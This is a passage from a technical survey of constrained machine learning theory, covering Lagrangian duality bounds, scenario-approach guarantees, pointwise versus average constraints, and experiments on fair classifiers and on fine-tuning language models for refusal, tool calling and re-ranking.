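One answer is to use all the predictors that training produces. The multiplier μᵢ starts at zero and grows by at least ηsᵢ in each round, so after T rounds it is at least η times the sum of the slacks. Dividing by ηT gives

average slack over the T rounds ≤ μᵢ / (ηT).

If the multiplier ends at 5 after 10,000 rounds with η = 0.01, the average slack is at most 0.05. Under strict feasibility the multipliers stay bounded, so this excess shrinks as the number of rounds grows. Chamon and colleagues conclude that a predictor that picks one of the T networks at random for each case exceeds the limit on the true average by at most ζᵢ plus a term proportional to 1/T. This bound requires neither convexity nor a rich class. The result also bounds the average objective by P★ + ρ + (2 + Δ)(Mν + ζ̄), but that bound requires the full set of assumptions.

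In the sine and cosine problem, choosing x = π/2 or x = 0 with equal probability gives an average sine and an average cosine of 0.5. The objective is then well below the P★ of 0.87, because no single x has both a sine and a cosine of 0.5. For A and B in the table, choosing each with probability 1/2 meets both limits exactly.

Rahimi and colleagues trace randomised predictors of this kind to Agarwal and colleagues and to Cotter and colleagues, who treat training as a game between a learner and an opponent who sets the multipliers. The guarantee applies to the mixture, so a bank that draws one predictor and uses it for every application may select one that violates a limit. If the bank draws again for each application, it may treat two identical applicants differently. Elenter and colleagues object that the user must store a growing collection of networks and that random decisions are harder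 to explain.

### Keeping the last predictor of a rich model

Most practitioners keep the network from the last round. Elenter and colleagues measured the risk of doing this on COMPAS, with limits on how much predictions may change when race or gender is altered. After their small network's accuracy had settled, each constraint but one was violated in 30% to 45% of the rounds, and at least one constraint was violated in 85% of them. Still, the last network stayed close to the randomised predictor in accuracy and in the size of its violations.

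Their theorem explains why the violations can be small. It bounds how far the requirement averages of any minimiser of the Lagrangian at the best multipliers can be from those of the best function in a rich space. The argument assumes a strongly convex objective, meaning one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The Lagrangian then has only one minimiser in the rich space, so there cannot be two whose violations cancel. A network that nearly minimises the same Lagrangian must be close to this minimiser, so its requirement averages must be close to the minimiser's. The bound shrinks like √ν, so reducing ν by a factor of a hundred reduces the bound by a factor of ten. In the experiments, increasing the model's capacity reduced the largest violation by up to a factor of ten.

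The assumptions are demanding. The requirement losses must be convex in the predictor's output, which excludes error rates. Squared error is strongly convex, but binary cross-entropy is strongly convex only if the scores stay within a fixed range. The requirements must also be independent near the optimum, so two that nearly duplicate each other weaken the bound. Elenter and colleagues average all the losses over the same distribution, which causes a further problem when there are several. If a requirement distribution contains inputs that the nominal distribution never produces, the objective is flat on those inputs and does not determine a unique predictor. The theorem also omits sampling error, which Elenter and colleagues list as future work.

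### Augmented Lagrangians

An augmented Lagrangian fits a parabola to the trade-off curve instead of a straight line, so it can reach solutions that every fixed weight misses. For a constraint with slack s and multiplier μ, *AL-CoLe* uses the term

μs + αs² if s ≥ −μ/(2α), and −μ²/(4α) otherwise,

where α > 0 sets the curvature. The second case is a constant, so a predictor gets no further credit for being far below the limit.

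In the sine and cosine problem with μ = 0.58 and α = 3, the minimum is at x = π/6, the true solution, and has a value of 0.87. The curvature has to be large enough, since with α = 1 the minimum is still at x = π/2. In the example with A, B and C, C is the only minimiser when the multipliers are zero and α is above 20.

*AL-CoLe* proves that the duality gap vanishes under fairly general conditions on continuity and boundedness, without convexity and without a rich class. Under further conditions, the best multipliers and curvature are finite, the solution exceeds each limit by at most ζᵢ, and its objective differs from P★ by at most

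(2 + Δ)ζ̄ + αmζ̄².

This bound does not contain ν. A second theorem shows that the last predictor becomes feasible on the sample, without averaging, if the multipliers and the curvature approach the best dual value in a suitable way and training gets ever closer to the minimum. The experimental results, again on COMPAS, were consistent with this. Changing the recorded gender altered 7.6% of the last predictor's predictions under the ordinary method and 1.5% under the augmented method, which was also slightly more accurate. The randomised version of the ordinary method did about as well as the augmented method.

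The further conditions fit neural networks poorly. They require every loss to be twice differentiable in the weights, but ReLU units have a kink at zero. They also require positive curvature in every direction that leaves the binding constraints unchanged. ReLU networks violate this because multiplying one layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves the network's function unchanged. The losses are flat along this direction, so the curvature is zero. The scaling factor can be arbitrarily large, so the set of good weights is also unbounded, which violates one of the general conditions unless the user restricts the weights. Sigmoid units avoid the kink and the rescaling, but a sigmoid unit with an output weight of zero can still have any input weights without affecting the network's output.

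*AL-CoLe* claims that constrained problems are PACC learnable with no leftover error. A more basic problem with this claim is that the bound includes the values of Δ and α for the sample problem, and it vanishes only if those values stay bounded as data accumulate. In the earlier counterexample with two predictors, sampling noise makes the better predictor violate the constraint by a tiny amount |τ̄|, and the augmented Lagrangian's penalty on that violation has to offset a difference of about 1/16 in the objective. The multipliers or the curvature must therefore grow as fast as the noise shrinks, so the bound stays roughly constant. Rahimi and colleagues add that the user has to tune α, and that a large α can make training numerically unstable.

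### The closure-realization gap

Rahimi and colleagues keep the ordinary Lagrangian and study how much constraint violation it can leave. To resolve the conflict between large and small classes, they use one of each. The true problem is defined over a kernel class that can approximate almost any function. For a Gaussian kernel, this class consists of weighted sums of bell-shaped functions and the limits of such sums. The learner searches only the functions in this class whose norm, a measure of size and roughness, is below a bound that grows slowly with the number of examples n, for instance as n^(1/4).

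This removes the leftover error from the value. For bounded losses, convex or not, D̂★ approaches P★ as the sample grows. If functions of moderate norm approximate the optimum well enough, the number of examples needed grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes about sixteen times the data, rather than the usual four times.

The closure-realization gap limits feasibility. At the best multipliers, the slopes of the dual function are weighted averages of the requirement values of different minimisers. The gap is the largest difference, over all slopes and requirements, between a slope and the requirement values of the minimiser closest to it. In the sine and cosine problem, the two minimisers have slacks of 0.5 and −0.5, and the slopes are all the values in between. The slope 0 is 0.5 away from both, so the gap is 0.5. If the dual function has only one slope at the best multipliers,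 all minimisers have the same requirement values and the gap is zero.

Their theorem states that, for large enough samples, the learned predictor exceeds each limit by at most the gap plus ε. The excess in the objective is at most ε plus the gap times 4B/ξ, where B bounds the size of the losses and ξ is the margin of strict feasibility. They also construct a problem with a gap of ¼ in which the learner can return a predictor that violates its constraint by exactly ¼, so the bound on violations cannot be improved in general. The feasibility guarantee also assumes that minimisers on the sample come to resemble minimisers of the true Lagrangian. Their general test for this assumption works only when almost every input has a single best output, in which case the gap is zero, so they had to verify the example with a gap of ¼ by hand.

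An example without constraints shows why no single sample size works for every distribution with these kernel classes. Suppose there are 2N equally likely small groups of inputs, and a coin toss decides the label of each group. A learner with N examples has seen at most half of the groups and can only guess on the others, so it errs on at least a quarter of all cases on average, even though the class contains almost perfect functions. This argument does not apply to a network of fixed size, because its capacity is finite. However, the rest of the theorem does not cover such a network, because it concerns kernel predictors that minimise the Lagrangian exactly. The gap also depends on the unknown distributions, so a user cannot compute it in advance.

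### Equality constraints

Some requirements set a target rather than a ceiling. Demographic parity, for example, requires a bank to approve the same share of each group as of all applicants. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (Barthakur and Chamon, 2025) extends the theory to requirements of the form E[h] = 0. The algorithm stays almost the same, but step 3 no longer replaces negative multipliers with zero. The multiplier for an equality can be negative because the average can miss its target on either side.

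Rewriting the equality as the inequality (E[h])² ≤ 0 does not avoid the problem, because it allows the same predictors and none of them is strictly feasible. A band −ε ≤ E[h] ≤ ε has an interior if ε is positive, but its effect on the solution is hard to predict. On COMPAS, a band of 0.0001 gave about the same difference in rates between groups as the exact equality, while a band of 0.01 gave a noticeably larger difference.

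Barthakur and Chamon replace strict feasibility with the assumption that the class can still meet the requirements after any small change in their targets, up or down, on both the true distributions and the samples. Their bound on |P★ − D̂★| has the same two parts as before and a third proportional to R(ν), the greatest distance, measured in the network's weights, from a nearly feasible network to a feasible one. The third part arises because the second step of the earlier proof tightened the limits to leave room for the network's approximation error, and an equality cannot be tightened. R(ν) is hard to estimate for a deep network, since two networks with almost the same outputs may have very different weights. The theorem bounds only the difference in value, so recovering a feasible predictor is still difficult.

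The assumption about targets is reasonable for approval rates, which a bank can usually move in both directions. It fails for two of the paper's applications. One trains a network to solve a differential equation by requiring the average squared error in the equation to be zero, and the other requires zero loss on every class of images. Neither average can be negative, so no predictor can meet a target slightly below zero. The method still worked in some of these tests. For an equation describing how a wave travels, the relative error fell from 2.46% with fixed penalty weights to 0.62%, and in a harder version from 56.0% to 30.7%, with large variation between runs. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes, accuracy was slightly lower than with ordinary training, at 75.17% against 76.11%. The multipliers were still informative. Their correlation with the test errors of the hundred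 classes was 0.89, although the network had fitted the training images of all the classes.

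## Guarantees for requirements that hold almost everywhere

The sample problem enforces a pointwise limit only at the sampled points, so a predictor that meets the limit there may still violate it on new cases, and its objective may be well below P★. For convex problems, control engineers in the 2000s derived a bound on how often such violations can occur that is the same for every distribution. The error in the objective depends on the distribution and can shrink so slowly as the sample grows that no realistic sample is large enough.

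### The scenario approach

The scenario approach takes a constraint that must hold for every value of an uncertain quantity and imposes it at N randomly drawn values instead. *Uncertain convex programs* (2005) showed that the resulting solution violates only a small share of the original constraints if N is large enough. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, found the best possible bound of this kind. For a convex problem with d decision variables, let V be the violation probability of the solution. Then

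P(V > ε) ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed over i from 0 to d − 1,

where the probability on the left refers to the draw of the N samples, and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. The right side is the chance of getting fewer than d successes in N trials that each succeed with probability ε.

Their example fits a straight line to 1,650 random points in the plane and looks for the narrowest strip around the line that contains all of them. The variables are the line's slope and intercept and the strip's width, so d = 3. With ε = 0.01, the right side is about 0.00001, so the strip has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing more than 1% of the distribution, whatever the distribution is. The formula is exact for this problem, so the strip misses d/(N + 1) of the distribution on average, or 0.18%.

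The bound depends on d because at most d of the sampled constraints can affect the solution, meaning that removing any one of them would change it. If the solution determined by d constraints has violation probability α, it satisfies all the other N − d constraints with probability (1 − α)^(N−d). An earlier bound multiplied this kind of term by the number of ways to choose d constraints out of N. For the strip, this gives 48.4, which is useless as a bound on a probability because it exceeds 1. Campi and Garatti use the fact that only one choice of d constraints determines the solution in any given sample. The probabilities of all the choices must therefore add up to 1 for every N, which fully determines the distribution of α.

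With ten variables and the same confidence, 2,942 samples keep the violation probability below 1%, and 29,513 keep it below 0.1%. A linear predictor with a thousand weights may need about 100,000 samples for an average violation probability of 1%. The theorem assumes the objective is known. A learner that estimates the objective from a separate sample can treat that sample as fixed, but this argument does not directly apply if the same examples are used in both the objective and the constraints.

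The theorem also requires convexity, which neural networks lack. *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach and an Extension to a Class* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros, 2013) extends it to problems that split into finitely many convex ones. For example, adding ten yes-or-no decisions to the strip problem would create 1,024 convex problems. Requiring each to fail with probability at most 0.00001/1,024 raises the number of samples only from 1,650 to about 2,400. For other non-convex problems, Hounie and colleagues point to later scenario theory that bounds the probability that a new case needs a relaxed limit.

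A simple counting argument also works for any finite class. A predictor with violation probability above ε passes N independent checks with probability below (1 − ε)^N. For a thousand predictors, 392 samples are enough to be 95% certain that no predictor with a violation probability above 2.5% passes every check. The uniform convergence bound used earlier needs 8,478 samples for the same guarantee. It is looser because it also covers the estimation of nonzero violation rates. The error ζ_I in the theorems below is therefore a pessimistic estimate for violations.

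### Why the objective is harder to estimate

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues also bound the difference between P★ and the optimal value of the sampled problem. With the number of samples that the scenario theorem requires for d, ε and the chosen confidence, the difference is at most the product of two factors. The first is the rate at which relaxing the constraint improves the objective, which they estimate from a strictly feasible candidate. The second, h(ε), is the largest violation that can occur anywhere if violations have probability at most ε.

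The size of h(ε) depends on how much probability lies near the worst case. If the data have n dimensions and are spread fairly evenly, a region of radius r has a probability proportional to rⁿ, so the number of samples needed to find a case within r of the worst one is proportional to 1/rⁿ. With ten dimensions, halving the error in the value takes 1,024 times as many samples. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues think this growth is inherent in estimating the value from samples.

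### A multiplier for every data point

Boero and colleagues analyse the same difficulty through the multipliers. For a single pointwise constraint ℓ ≤ c on a requirement distribution D, the Lagrangian is

L = E₀[ℓ₀(f, z)] + E[λ(z) (ℓ(f, z) − c)],

where z = (x, y) is a data point and E is the average over D. The multiplier λ reweights the data. Multiplying the density of D by λ gives a new weighting, P_λ(z) = λ(z)D(z), whose total need not be 1. At the best multiplier λ★, this weighting is concentrated where the limit is costly to meet. In the sample problem, Chamon and Ribeiro adjust each example's multiplier after each round of training in proportion to the slack of that example alone.

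The best weighting measures sensitivity. If the limit at each z rises by u(z), the optimal value of the dual problem falls by at most the total of u under this weighting. Dividing by the probability density of z gives

λ★(z) = sensitivity at z / probability of sampling z.

A large multiplier therefore marks cases that matter a great deal to the solution and rarely appear in a sample.

For example, suppose we minimise (θ − 1)² subject to θ ≤ x for almost every x, where θ lies between −1 and 1. Let x be 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. For any positive p, the solution is θ = 0 and P★ = 1. Allowing θ to exceed x by 0.1 when x = 0 would lower the objective from 1 to 0.81, a fall of about 2 × 0.1. The sensitivity at x = 0 is therefore 2 for every positive p, but the multiplier there is 2/p.

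| Probability p of x = 0 | Multiplier at x = 0 | Chance that 1,000 samples miss x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | practically 0 |
| 1% | 200 | 0.004% |
| 0.01% | 20,000 | 90% |

If the sample misses x = 0, the sample problem returns θ = 1, with an objective of 0 instead of 1. No other learning rule could fix this, because 1,000 samples usually look the same whether p is zero or 0.01%, and if p were zero, θ = 1 would be the right answer and P★ would be 0.

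### The bounded-multiplier theorem

Theorem 1 of Boero and colleagues assumes that λ★ exists and never exceeds some number γ. Let D★ be the optimal value of the true dual problem and D̂★ that of the sample dual problem. With probability at least 1 − 3δ,

|D★ − D̂★| ≤ 2ζ₀ + γζ,

where ζ₀ and ζ are the uniform convergence errors for the objective and the constraint loss.

The proof bounds the difference from both sides.

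1. Evaluate λ★ at each sampled point and use these numbers as multipliers in the sample problem. For any predictor, the two Lagrangians then differ by at most ζ₀ + γζ, because multiplying a loss by weights of at most γ magnifies its sampling error at most γ times. D★ therefore exceeds D̂★ by at most ζ₀ + γζ.
2. Take the best multipliers of the sample problem and use them as weights on the sampled points in the true problem. The constraint terms are then identical, so the Lagrangians differ by at most ζ₀, and D̂★ exceeds D★ by at most ζ₀.

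Together these steps give a bound of ζ₀ + γζ, slightly better than the published one. The magnification in step 1 holds when ζ comes from Rademacher complexity, which measures how strongly the losses in a class can correlate with random plus and minus signs on a sample.

With ζ₀ = ζ = 0.01, the published bound is 0.06 for the first row of the table above and 2.02 for the second. The optimal values of the true and sampled problems both lie between 0 and 1 in this example, so a bound of 2.02 is of no use, even though 1,000 samples would almost certainly be enough to find the solution in the second case. Boundedness is therefore enough for learning the value, but the bound can be far too cautious.

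Strict feasibility does not provide γ because it bounds only the total sensitivity, as it does for average limits. In the example, θ = −0.1 has a margin of 0.1 and an objective of 1.21, which is 0.21 above D★, so the total sensitivity is at most 0.21/0.1 = 2.1. The same total can be spread over half of the data or concentrated on one case in a million.

### When one point has all the sensitivity

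Now suppose that x varies continuously between 0 and 1 and can come arbitrarily close to 0. The solution is still θ = 0 and all the sensitivity is at x = 0, but that point has probability zero. The multiplier would have to be infinite there, so Theorem 1 does not apply. This is the example from the discussion of pointwise limits on a sample, where the learned θ is the smallest sampled x.

The error in the value is 1 − (1 − θ)² = 2θ − θ², and the violation probability is F(θ), where F(t) is the probability that x ≤ t. The smallest of N samples exceeds t with probability (1 − F(t))^N. Setting this probability to 0.05 and solving for t gives a bound on θ that holds with 95% confidence. This table gives these bounds instead of the typical values in the earlier table.

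| Distribution of x | Samples | θ at most | Error in the value at most | Violation probability at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1,000 | 0.0030 | 0.0060 | 0.30% |
| F(x) = exp(1 − 1/x) | 1,000 | 0.147 | 0.272 | 0.30% |
| Uniform | 1,000,000 | 0.000003 | 0.000006 | 0.0003% |
| F(x) = exp(1 − 1/x) | 1,000,000 | 0.073 | 0.140 | 0.0003% |

The violation probabilities agree because (1 − ε)^N is the scenario formula with d = 1, which is the same for every continuous distribution. But the error in the value shrinks like 1/N under the uniform distribution and only like 1/ln N under the exponential one. Reducing the error to 0.006 under the exponential distribution would take about 10¹⁴⁵ samples.

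Uniform convergence holds at the usual rate here, because the objective does not depend on x and the sampling error in the average of θ − x is the same for every θ. It does not help, however, because the solution depends only on the smallest possible x, and averages carry almost no information about that value.

Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues use the same constraint to show that sampling cannot achieve exact feasibility. If no single point has positive probability, then with probability one the smallest sample is above zero and the learned θ violates the true constraint. They expect the same failure whenever the worst cases together have probability zero.

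### Convex classes

Boero and colleagues then turn from the dual value to the predictor itself. Their convex result assumes a convex class, such as linear predictors or kernel methods, a convex constraint loss and a strongly convex objective, as well as multipliers bounded by γ. With probability at least 1 − 6δ, the solution f̂ of the sample problem satisfies

|E₀[ℓ₀(f̂, z)] − P★| ≤ 3ζ₀ + γζ

and has a violation probability of at most ζ_I, the uniform convergence error for the count of violations. Only the lower side of the first inequality is new and needs the multipliers, since the rest already follows from uniform convergence.

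Under a second result, for learners that solve the sample dual problem, minimising the Lagrangian at the best multipliers gives the same predictor as solving the constrained sample problem. The proof relies on the Lagrangian having only one minimiser. As with average limits, this can fail when the requirement applies to inputs that the objective never uses. Suppose the objective is (f(a) − 1)² at an input a, the requirement is f(b) ≤ 0 at another input b, and the class contains every pair of values between −1 and 1. Meeting the requirement does not raise the lowest achievable objective, so its best multiplier is zero, and minimising the Lagrangian allows f(b) to be 1. Chatbot training has separate inputs of this kind when it measures the objective on benign prompts and the requirement on harmful ones. Solving the constrained sample problem directly avoids this failure, because its solution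 must meet the limit at b.

### Neural networks

For a non-convex class the theory compares the class with its convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of its predictors. It assumes that some predictor in the class lies within ν of any such average at almost every point of D, and within ν₀ of it on average over D₀. The first condition is stricter than its counterpart for average limits, because an error confined to a few inputs can break a pointwise limit. If the losses change by at most M times the change in the prediction, the duality gap is at most

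Δ_gap = Mν × (total sensitivity) + Mν₀.

Here the total sensitivity is that of the problem over the convex hull, with that problem's limit tightened by Mν. The error of the sample problem's solution is then at most Δ_gap + 3ζ₀ + γζ, and its violation probability is still at most ζ_I. Chamon and Ribeiro's 2020 theorem had a leftover error of much the same form, but the theorem bounded the objective only from above.

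The sampling term γζ grows as sensitive cases become rarer, because γ is at least their sensitivity divided by their probability. The other error term, Δ_gap, is 0.03 however rare these cases are, if M = 1, ν = ν₀ = 0.01 and the total sensitivity is 2. A larger network can reduce Δ_gap but cannot make up for cases missing from the sample. The losses must still be convex in the prediction, so this result does not cover limits on a zero-or-one loss, although the corresponding theory for average limits does.

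Solving the constrained sample problem exactly is rarely possible for a network, so the result for the dual problem matters more in practice. Boero and colleagues state that at least one minimiser of the sample Lagrangian at the best multipliers has a violation probability of at most ζ_I and an objective within

max(Δ_gap, Δ_slack) + 3ζ₀ + γζ

of P★. The slackness term Δ_slack is minus the average of λₙ(ℓₙ − c) over the sampled points, where λₙ and ℓₙ are the multiplier and the loss at point n. The theory does not bound it, but a user can compute it after training. As with average limits, training may return a minimiser that the result does not cover.

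Even the claim about one minimiser is wrong in general. The proof sets negative slacks to zero before averaging them, the same mistake that affected the theorem for average constraints. With average constraints, the violations could cancel only if there were at least two requirements. One pointwise requirement is enough, because it puts a separate constraint on every sampled point. Suppose two inputs are equally likely, the right answer is 0.2 on both, the objective is squared error, and the prediction must never exceed 0.2. The class has three predictors.

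| Predictor | Prediction at x₁ | Prediction at x₂ | Objective | Lagrangian with both multipliers at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The Lagrangians of A and B average 0.01 for any pair of multipliers, so the dual value cannot exceed 0.01, and the multipliers in the table attain it. The minimisers at these multipliers are A and B, and each violates the limit on half of the cases. C is the only feasible predictor. The example meets the theorem's assumptions, with ν = 0.15 and a margin of 0.2 for C. The slackness term is zero for both A and B, so it does not detect these violations.

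It works better to check the trained predictor directly. If it meets the limit at every sampled point, its violation probability is at most ζ_I, regardless of how the user found the predictor. Hounie and colleagues reduce the risk of cancellation by training with an augmented Lagrangian. In the table, C is the only minimiser at zero multipliers when the curvature α exceeds 6.

### Capping the multipliers

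When the best multiplier is unbounded or very large, Boero and colleagues propose capping it at a chosen γ. In training, this means replacing any multiplier above γ with γ after each update. They prove that the capped dual problem is the dual of a relaxed problem,

minimum over f and u of E₀[ℓ₀(f, z)] + γE[|u(z)|], subject to ℓ(f, z) ≤ c + u(z) almost everywhere,

in which every case may exceed the limit by a slack u(z) at a price of γ per unit. To see why, collect the terms of the relaxed problem's Lagrangian that contain the slack at one point, γ|u| − λu. If λ is at most γ, the minimum is zero, at u = 0. If λ is larger, increasing u lowers the expression without limit, so such a multiplier can never be optimal.

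For the capped problem, Theorem 2 requires only uniform convergence. With probability at least 1 − 5δ, the value the learner computes from the sample is within 2ζ₀ + γζ of the optimal value of the capped dual problem. A lower cap makes this optimal value easier to estimate but allows larger violations. Boero and colleagues fit a polynomial to noisy samples from a sine wave, choosing the one that varies least while staying within a fixed distance of every sample. A cap of 1.3 relaxes the limit at a small fraction of the samples and produces a smoother curve that generalises better.

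The best slack for a given predictor is just its excess over the limit, so the relaxed problem is the same as minimising

E₀[ℓ₀(f, z)] + γE[max(ℓ(f, z) − c, 0)].

As with average limits, a linear penalty for relaxing the limits thus amounts to a fixed weight on violations, but here a case far below the limit does not offset a violation elsewhere. For convex problems under the usual conditions, minimising this penalised objective and solving the capped dual problem give the same value. The two values differ in the example with A, B and C. Minimising the penalised objective selects C whenever γ exceeds 0.6, but A and B still minimise the Lagrangian at the capped dual's best multipliers.

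With the cap, the limit no longer has to hold almost everywhere, but the average excess is still bounded. Any predictor that is feasible for the original problem incurs no penalty, so the minimum of the penalised objective is at most P★. If the objective lies between 0 and 1, the average excess is therefore at most 1/γ. With γ = 100, it is at most 0.01, and by Markov's inequality at most 10% of cases can exceed the limit by 0.1 or more. These bounds apply to the exact minimiser under the true distribution, and a learned predictor adds sampling error.

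The cases with the largest multipliers lose protection, and these are often the rare ones. In the example where x = 0 has probability p, the relaxed problem minimises (θ − 1)² + γpθ for θ between 0 and 1, so θ is 1 − γp/2, or 0 if that is negative. With γ = 100, a group that makes up half of the data keeps its full protection, at θ = 0. The limit is exceeded by 0.5 for a group that makes up 1% of the data, and by 0.995 for one that makes up 0.01%, which is almost as much as if there were no limit. Protection therefore depends on the size of the group, as it does under an average limit, although pointwise limits were meant to remove that dependence.

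### A quadratic price for slack

In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie and colleagues penalize the slack by βE[u²] instead of γE[|u|]. As with relaxed average limits, the best slack is proportional to the multiplier, u = λ/(2β), so every limit with a positive multiplier loosens a little. Substituting this slack subtracts E[λ²]/(4β) from the dual function, which discourages large multipliers without a fixed cap. As β grows, the relaxed problem approaches the original one, which has a hard limit.

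The two penalties also distribute violations differently. Suppose ten cases must exceed the limit by a total of 1. The linear penalty is the same whether one case has all of the excess or each has 0.1, but the quadratic penalty is ten times as high when one case has it all. A linear penalty therefore suits data with a few wrong labels that training should not try to fit, while a quadratic penalty suits requirements for which many small violations are better than one large one.

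When the constraint is θ ≤ x and x is uniform, the relaxed solutions have simple formulas. The table pairs linear and quadratic penalties that give the same largest multiplier.

| Price of slack u | Largest multiplier | θ | Objective (P★ = 1) | Violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16u | 16 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 11% |
| 40u² | 16 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 20% |
| 100u | 100 | 0.020 | 0.96 | 2.0% |
| 1,300u² | 100 | 0.038 | 0.92 | 3.8% |

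The largest multiplier determines the sampling term γζ. For the same largest multiplier, the linear price leaves about half as many violations here, because every violated case has the maximum multiplier and fewer cases are needed to reach a total sensitivity of nearly 2. Under the distribution F(x) = exp(1 − 1/x), the price 100u gives θ = 0.195 and a violation probability of 1.6%, whereas the unrelaxed sample problem with 1,000 samples keeps violations below 0.3% with 95% confidence. The relaxation therefore makes the value easier to estimate but violations more frequent, so it is a poor choice for a user who cares only about how often the limit fails.

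Hounie and colleagues do not derive finite-sample bounds for the quadratic penalty on slack, but a bound of the same type as Theorem 2 should follow. If no loss exceeds the limit by more than B, no slack needs to exceed B, so no multiplier needs to exceed 2βB, and 2βB can replace γ. A high β then magnifies the sampling error of the constraint loss, as a high cap does.

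## Experiments that compare average and pointwise requirements

The bounds in these theorems are too loose to predict how a pointwise limit will change a real neural network, so experiments are needed. In 2020, Chamon and Ribeiro trained a small network on Adult, a census dataset, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Without constraints, reversing the recorded gender changed about 8% of the network's predictions on test data. With a pointwise limit on how far a prediction could move, the reversal changed less than 1%. The people with the largest multipliers were more often non-white, married or born outside the United States. Chamon and Ribeiro acknowledge that in a case this simple, masking gender in the training data would also have made the classifier invariant. Newer experiments compare pointwise limits with average limits and fixed penalties.

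### Three language-model tasks

The widest comparison is the one that Hounie and colleagues published in July 2026. They fine-tuned small language models on three tasks.

- **Safe refusal.** A Llama model with 7 billion parameters must give a refusal a high probability on harmful prompts and a low one on harmless prompts. The objective is to stay close to the original, helpful model on harmless prompts, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The harmful prompts are about 12,000 examples from three of the 14 harm categories in BeaverTails, a dataset with human safety labels.
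- **Tool calling.** A model with a billion parameters must decide whether to answer directly, call a tool, ask for missing information or say that no suitable tool exists. The limits apply to the average log-probability per token, which must be high for the right behaviour and low for the wrong ones. The objective is again to stay close to a reference model. The 10,500 training examples come from the When2Call dataset.
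- **Passage re-ranking.** A model scores ten passages for a search query, only one of which is relevant. The objective favours short passages, and the limit requires the relevant passage to outscore each of the others by a set margin. The data are 50,000 queries from MS MARCO, a standard search dataset.

The table gives the results on test data. The CVaR of the constraint loss covers the worst 5% of cases. Lower is better for both measures.

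| Task | Measure | Fixed penalty | Average limit | Pointwise limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-ranking | CVaR | 105 ± 10 | 120 ± 23 | 2.4 ± 0.5 |
| Re-ranking | Objective | 33 ± 5 | 42 ± 2 | 8.2 ± 0.02 |
| Tool calling | CVaR | 16 ± 5 | 18 ± 2 | 9.4 ± 0.8 |
| Tool calling | Objective | 8.16 ± 0.04 | 7 ± 1 | 7.5 ± 0.5 |
| Safe refusal | CVaR | 0.32 ± 0.03 | 0.31 ± 0.04 | 0.09 ± 0.002 |
| Safe refusal | Objective | 1.9 ± 0.8 | 0.38 ± 0.03 | 0.19 ± 0.06 |

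Pointwise limits gave the smallest CVaR in all three tasks. Hounie and colleagues write that pointwise limits also gave a lower objective than average limits in every task. Their results support this for re-ranking and safe refusal, but in tool calling the objective is 7.5 with pointwise limits and 7 with average limits. The tool-calling runs vary too much to show a clear difference in either direction.

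### How a stricter limit could come with a better objective

It is surprising for a pointwise limit to give a lower objective than an average one, because any predictor that meets the pointwise limit also meets the average limit. With the same limit and data, the average problem therefore allows more predictors, and its exact minimum on the training data cannot be higher. This rule applies to the tool-calling experiment because the selected runs of both methods used the same limits (at least −2 for the right behaviour and at most −20 for a wrong one).

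Hounie and colleagues explain the lower objectives by saying that a single multiplier penalizes some inputs too heavily. That cannot be the reason if both methods solve their problems exactly with the same limit, because the pointwise solution would then also be feasible for the average problem. At least one of three other causes must be involved.

One possible factor is inexact optimisation. Training takes a single gradient step on the network per multiplier update, so neither method is sure to get near its minimum. The safety runs with average limits show how much this could matter. In one set of results, tightening the limit on the log-probability of a refusal from −0.32 to −0.24 lowered the divergence from 0.34 to 0.17, which could not happen with exact solutions on the training data. In another set from the same paper, the run with the tighter limit has a divergence of 5 ± 1.

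The two methods may also have had different limits. In re-ranking, the average runs required a mean margin of 50 to 100, while the pointwise runs required a margin of at least 1 or 3 every time. A model with a margin of exactly 3 everywhere would meet either pointwise limit but fail every average one, so the rule about larger sets does not apply. The choice of limit also has a large effect on the objective, which was 1.7 with an average limit of 50 and 40.3 with a limit of 100. For pointwise limits of 1 and 3, the detailed results give objectives of 0.5 and 1.3, neither of which matches the 8.2 in the summary.

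Finally, the rule applies to training data, but the table reports results on test data. A predictor with a slightly worse training objective can do better on new cases if it overfits less. The published results are not enough to tell which of these three explanations is right, but training objectives for matched limits would help.

### Helpfulness at full refusal

Someone choosing a method would learn more from comparing how much helpfulness each one loses at the same level of safety. To measure helpfulness, Hounie and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare each model's answers with the original model's on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions. The win rate is adjusted for length, and 50% means that neither model did better overall. They counted a response to a harmful prompt as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot".

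| Training | Refusals on BeaverTails | Win rate | Harmless responses on PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0% | 50.0% | 29.9% |
| Average limit, −0.32 | 39.7% | 49.6% | 56.8% |
| Average limit, −0.28 | 70.0% | 44.2% | 88.0% |
| Average limit, −0.24 | 100.0% | 41.2% | 96.4% |
| Pointwise limit | 99.8% | 45.0% | 96.6% |
| Relaxed pointwise limit, β = 20 | 73.0% | 46.8% | 76.6% |
| Relaxed pointwise limit, β = 10 | 49.3% | 48.4% | 61.2% |

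At nearly full refusal, the win rate fell by 5 percentage points with the pointwise limit and by about 9 with the average limit. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, so sampling alone gives each win rate a standard error of up to about 1.8 points. The 3.8-point gap between the two methods is therefore suggestive but could be partly due to chance.

The reason for the gap is also unclear. Hounie and colleagues attribute it to a much larger divergence from the original model under the average limit, and the figure of 5 supports that explanation. But the divergences reported with these win rates are 0.17 and 0.15, which are too close to explain much of the gap.

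Safe-DPO, an existing method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, did far worse than training with either average or pointwise limits. At its strictest setting, it refused 74.7% of harmful prompts and had a win rate of 15.7%.

### Re-ranking and tool calling in practical terms

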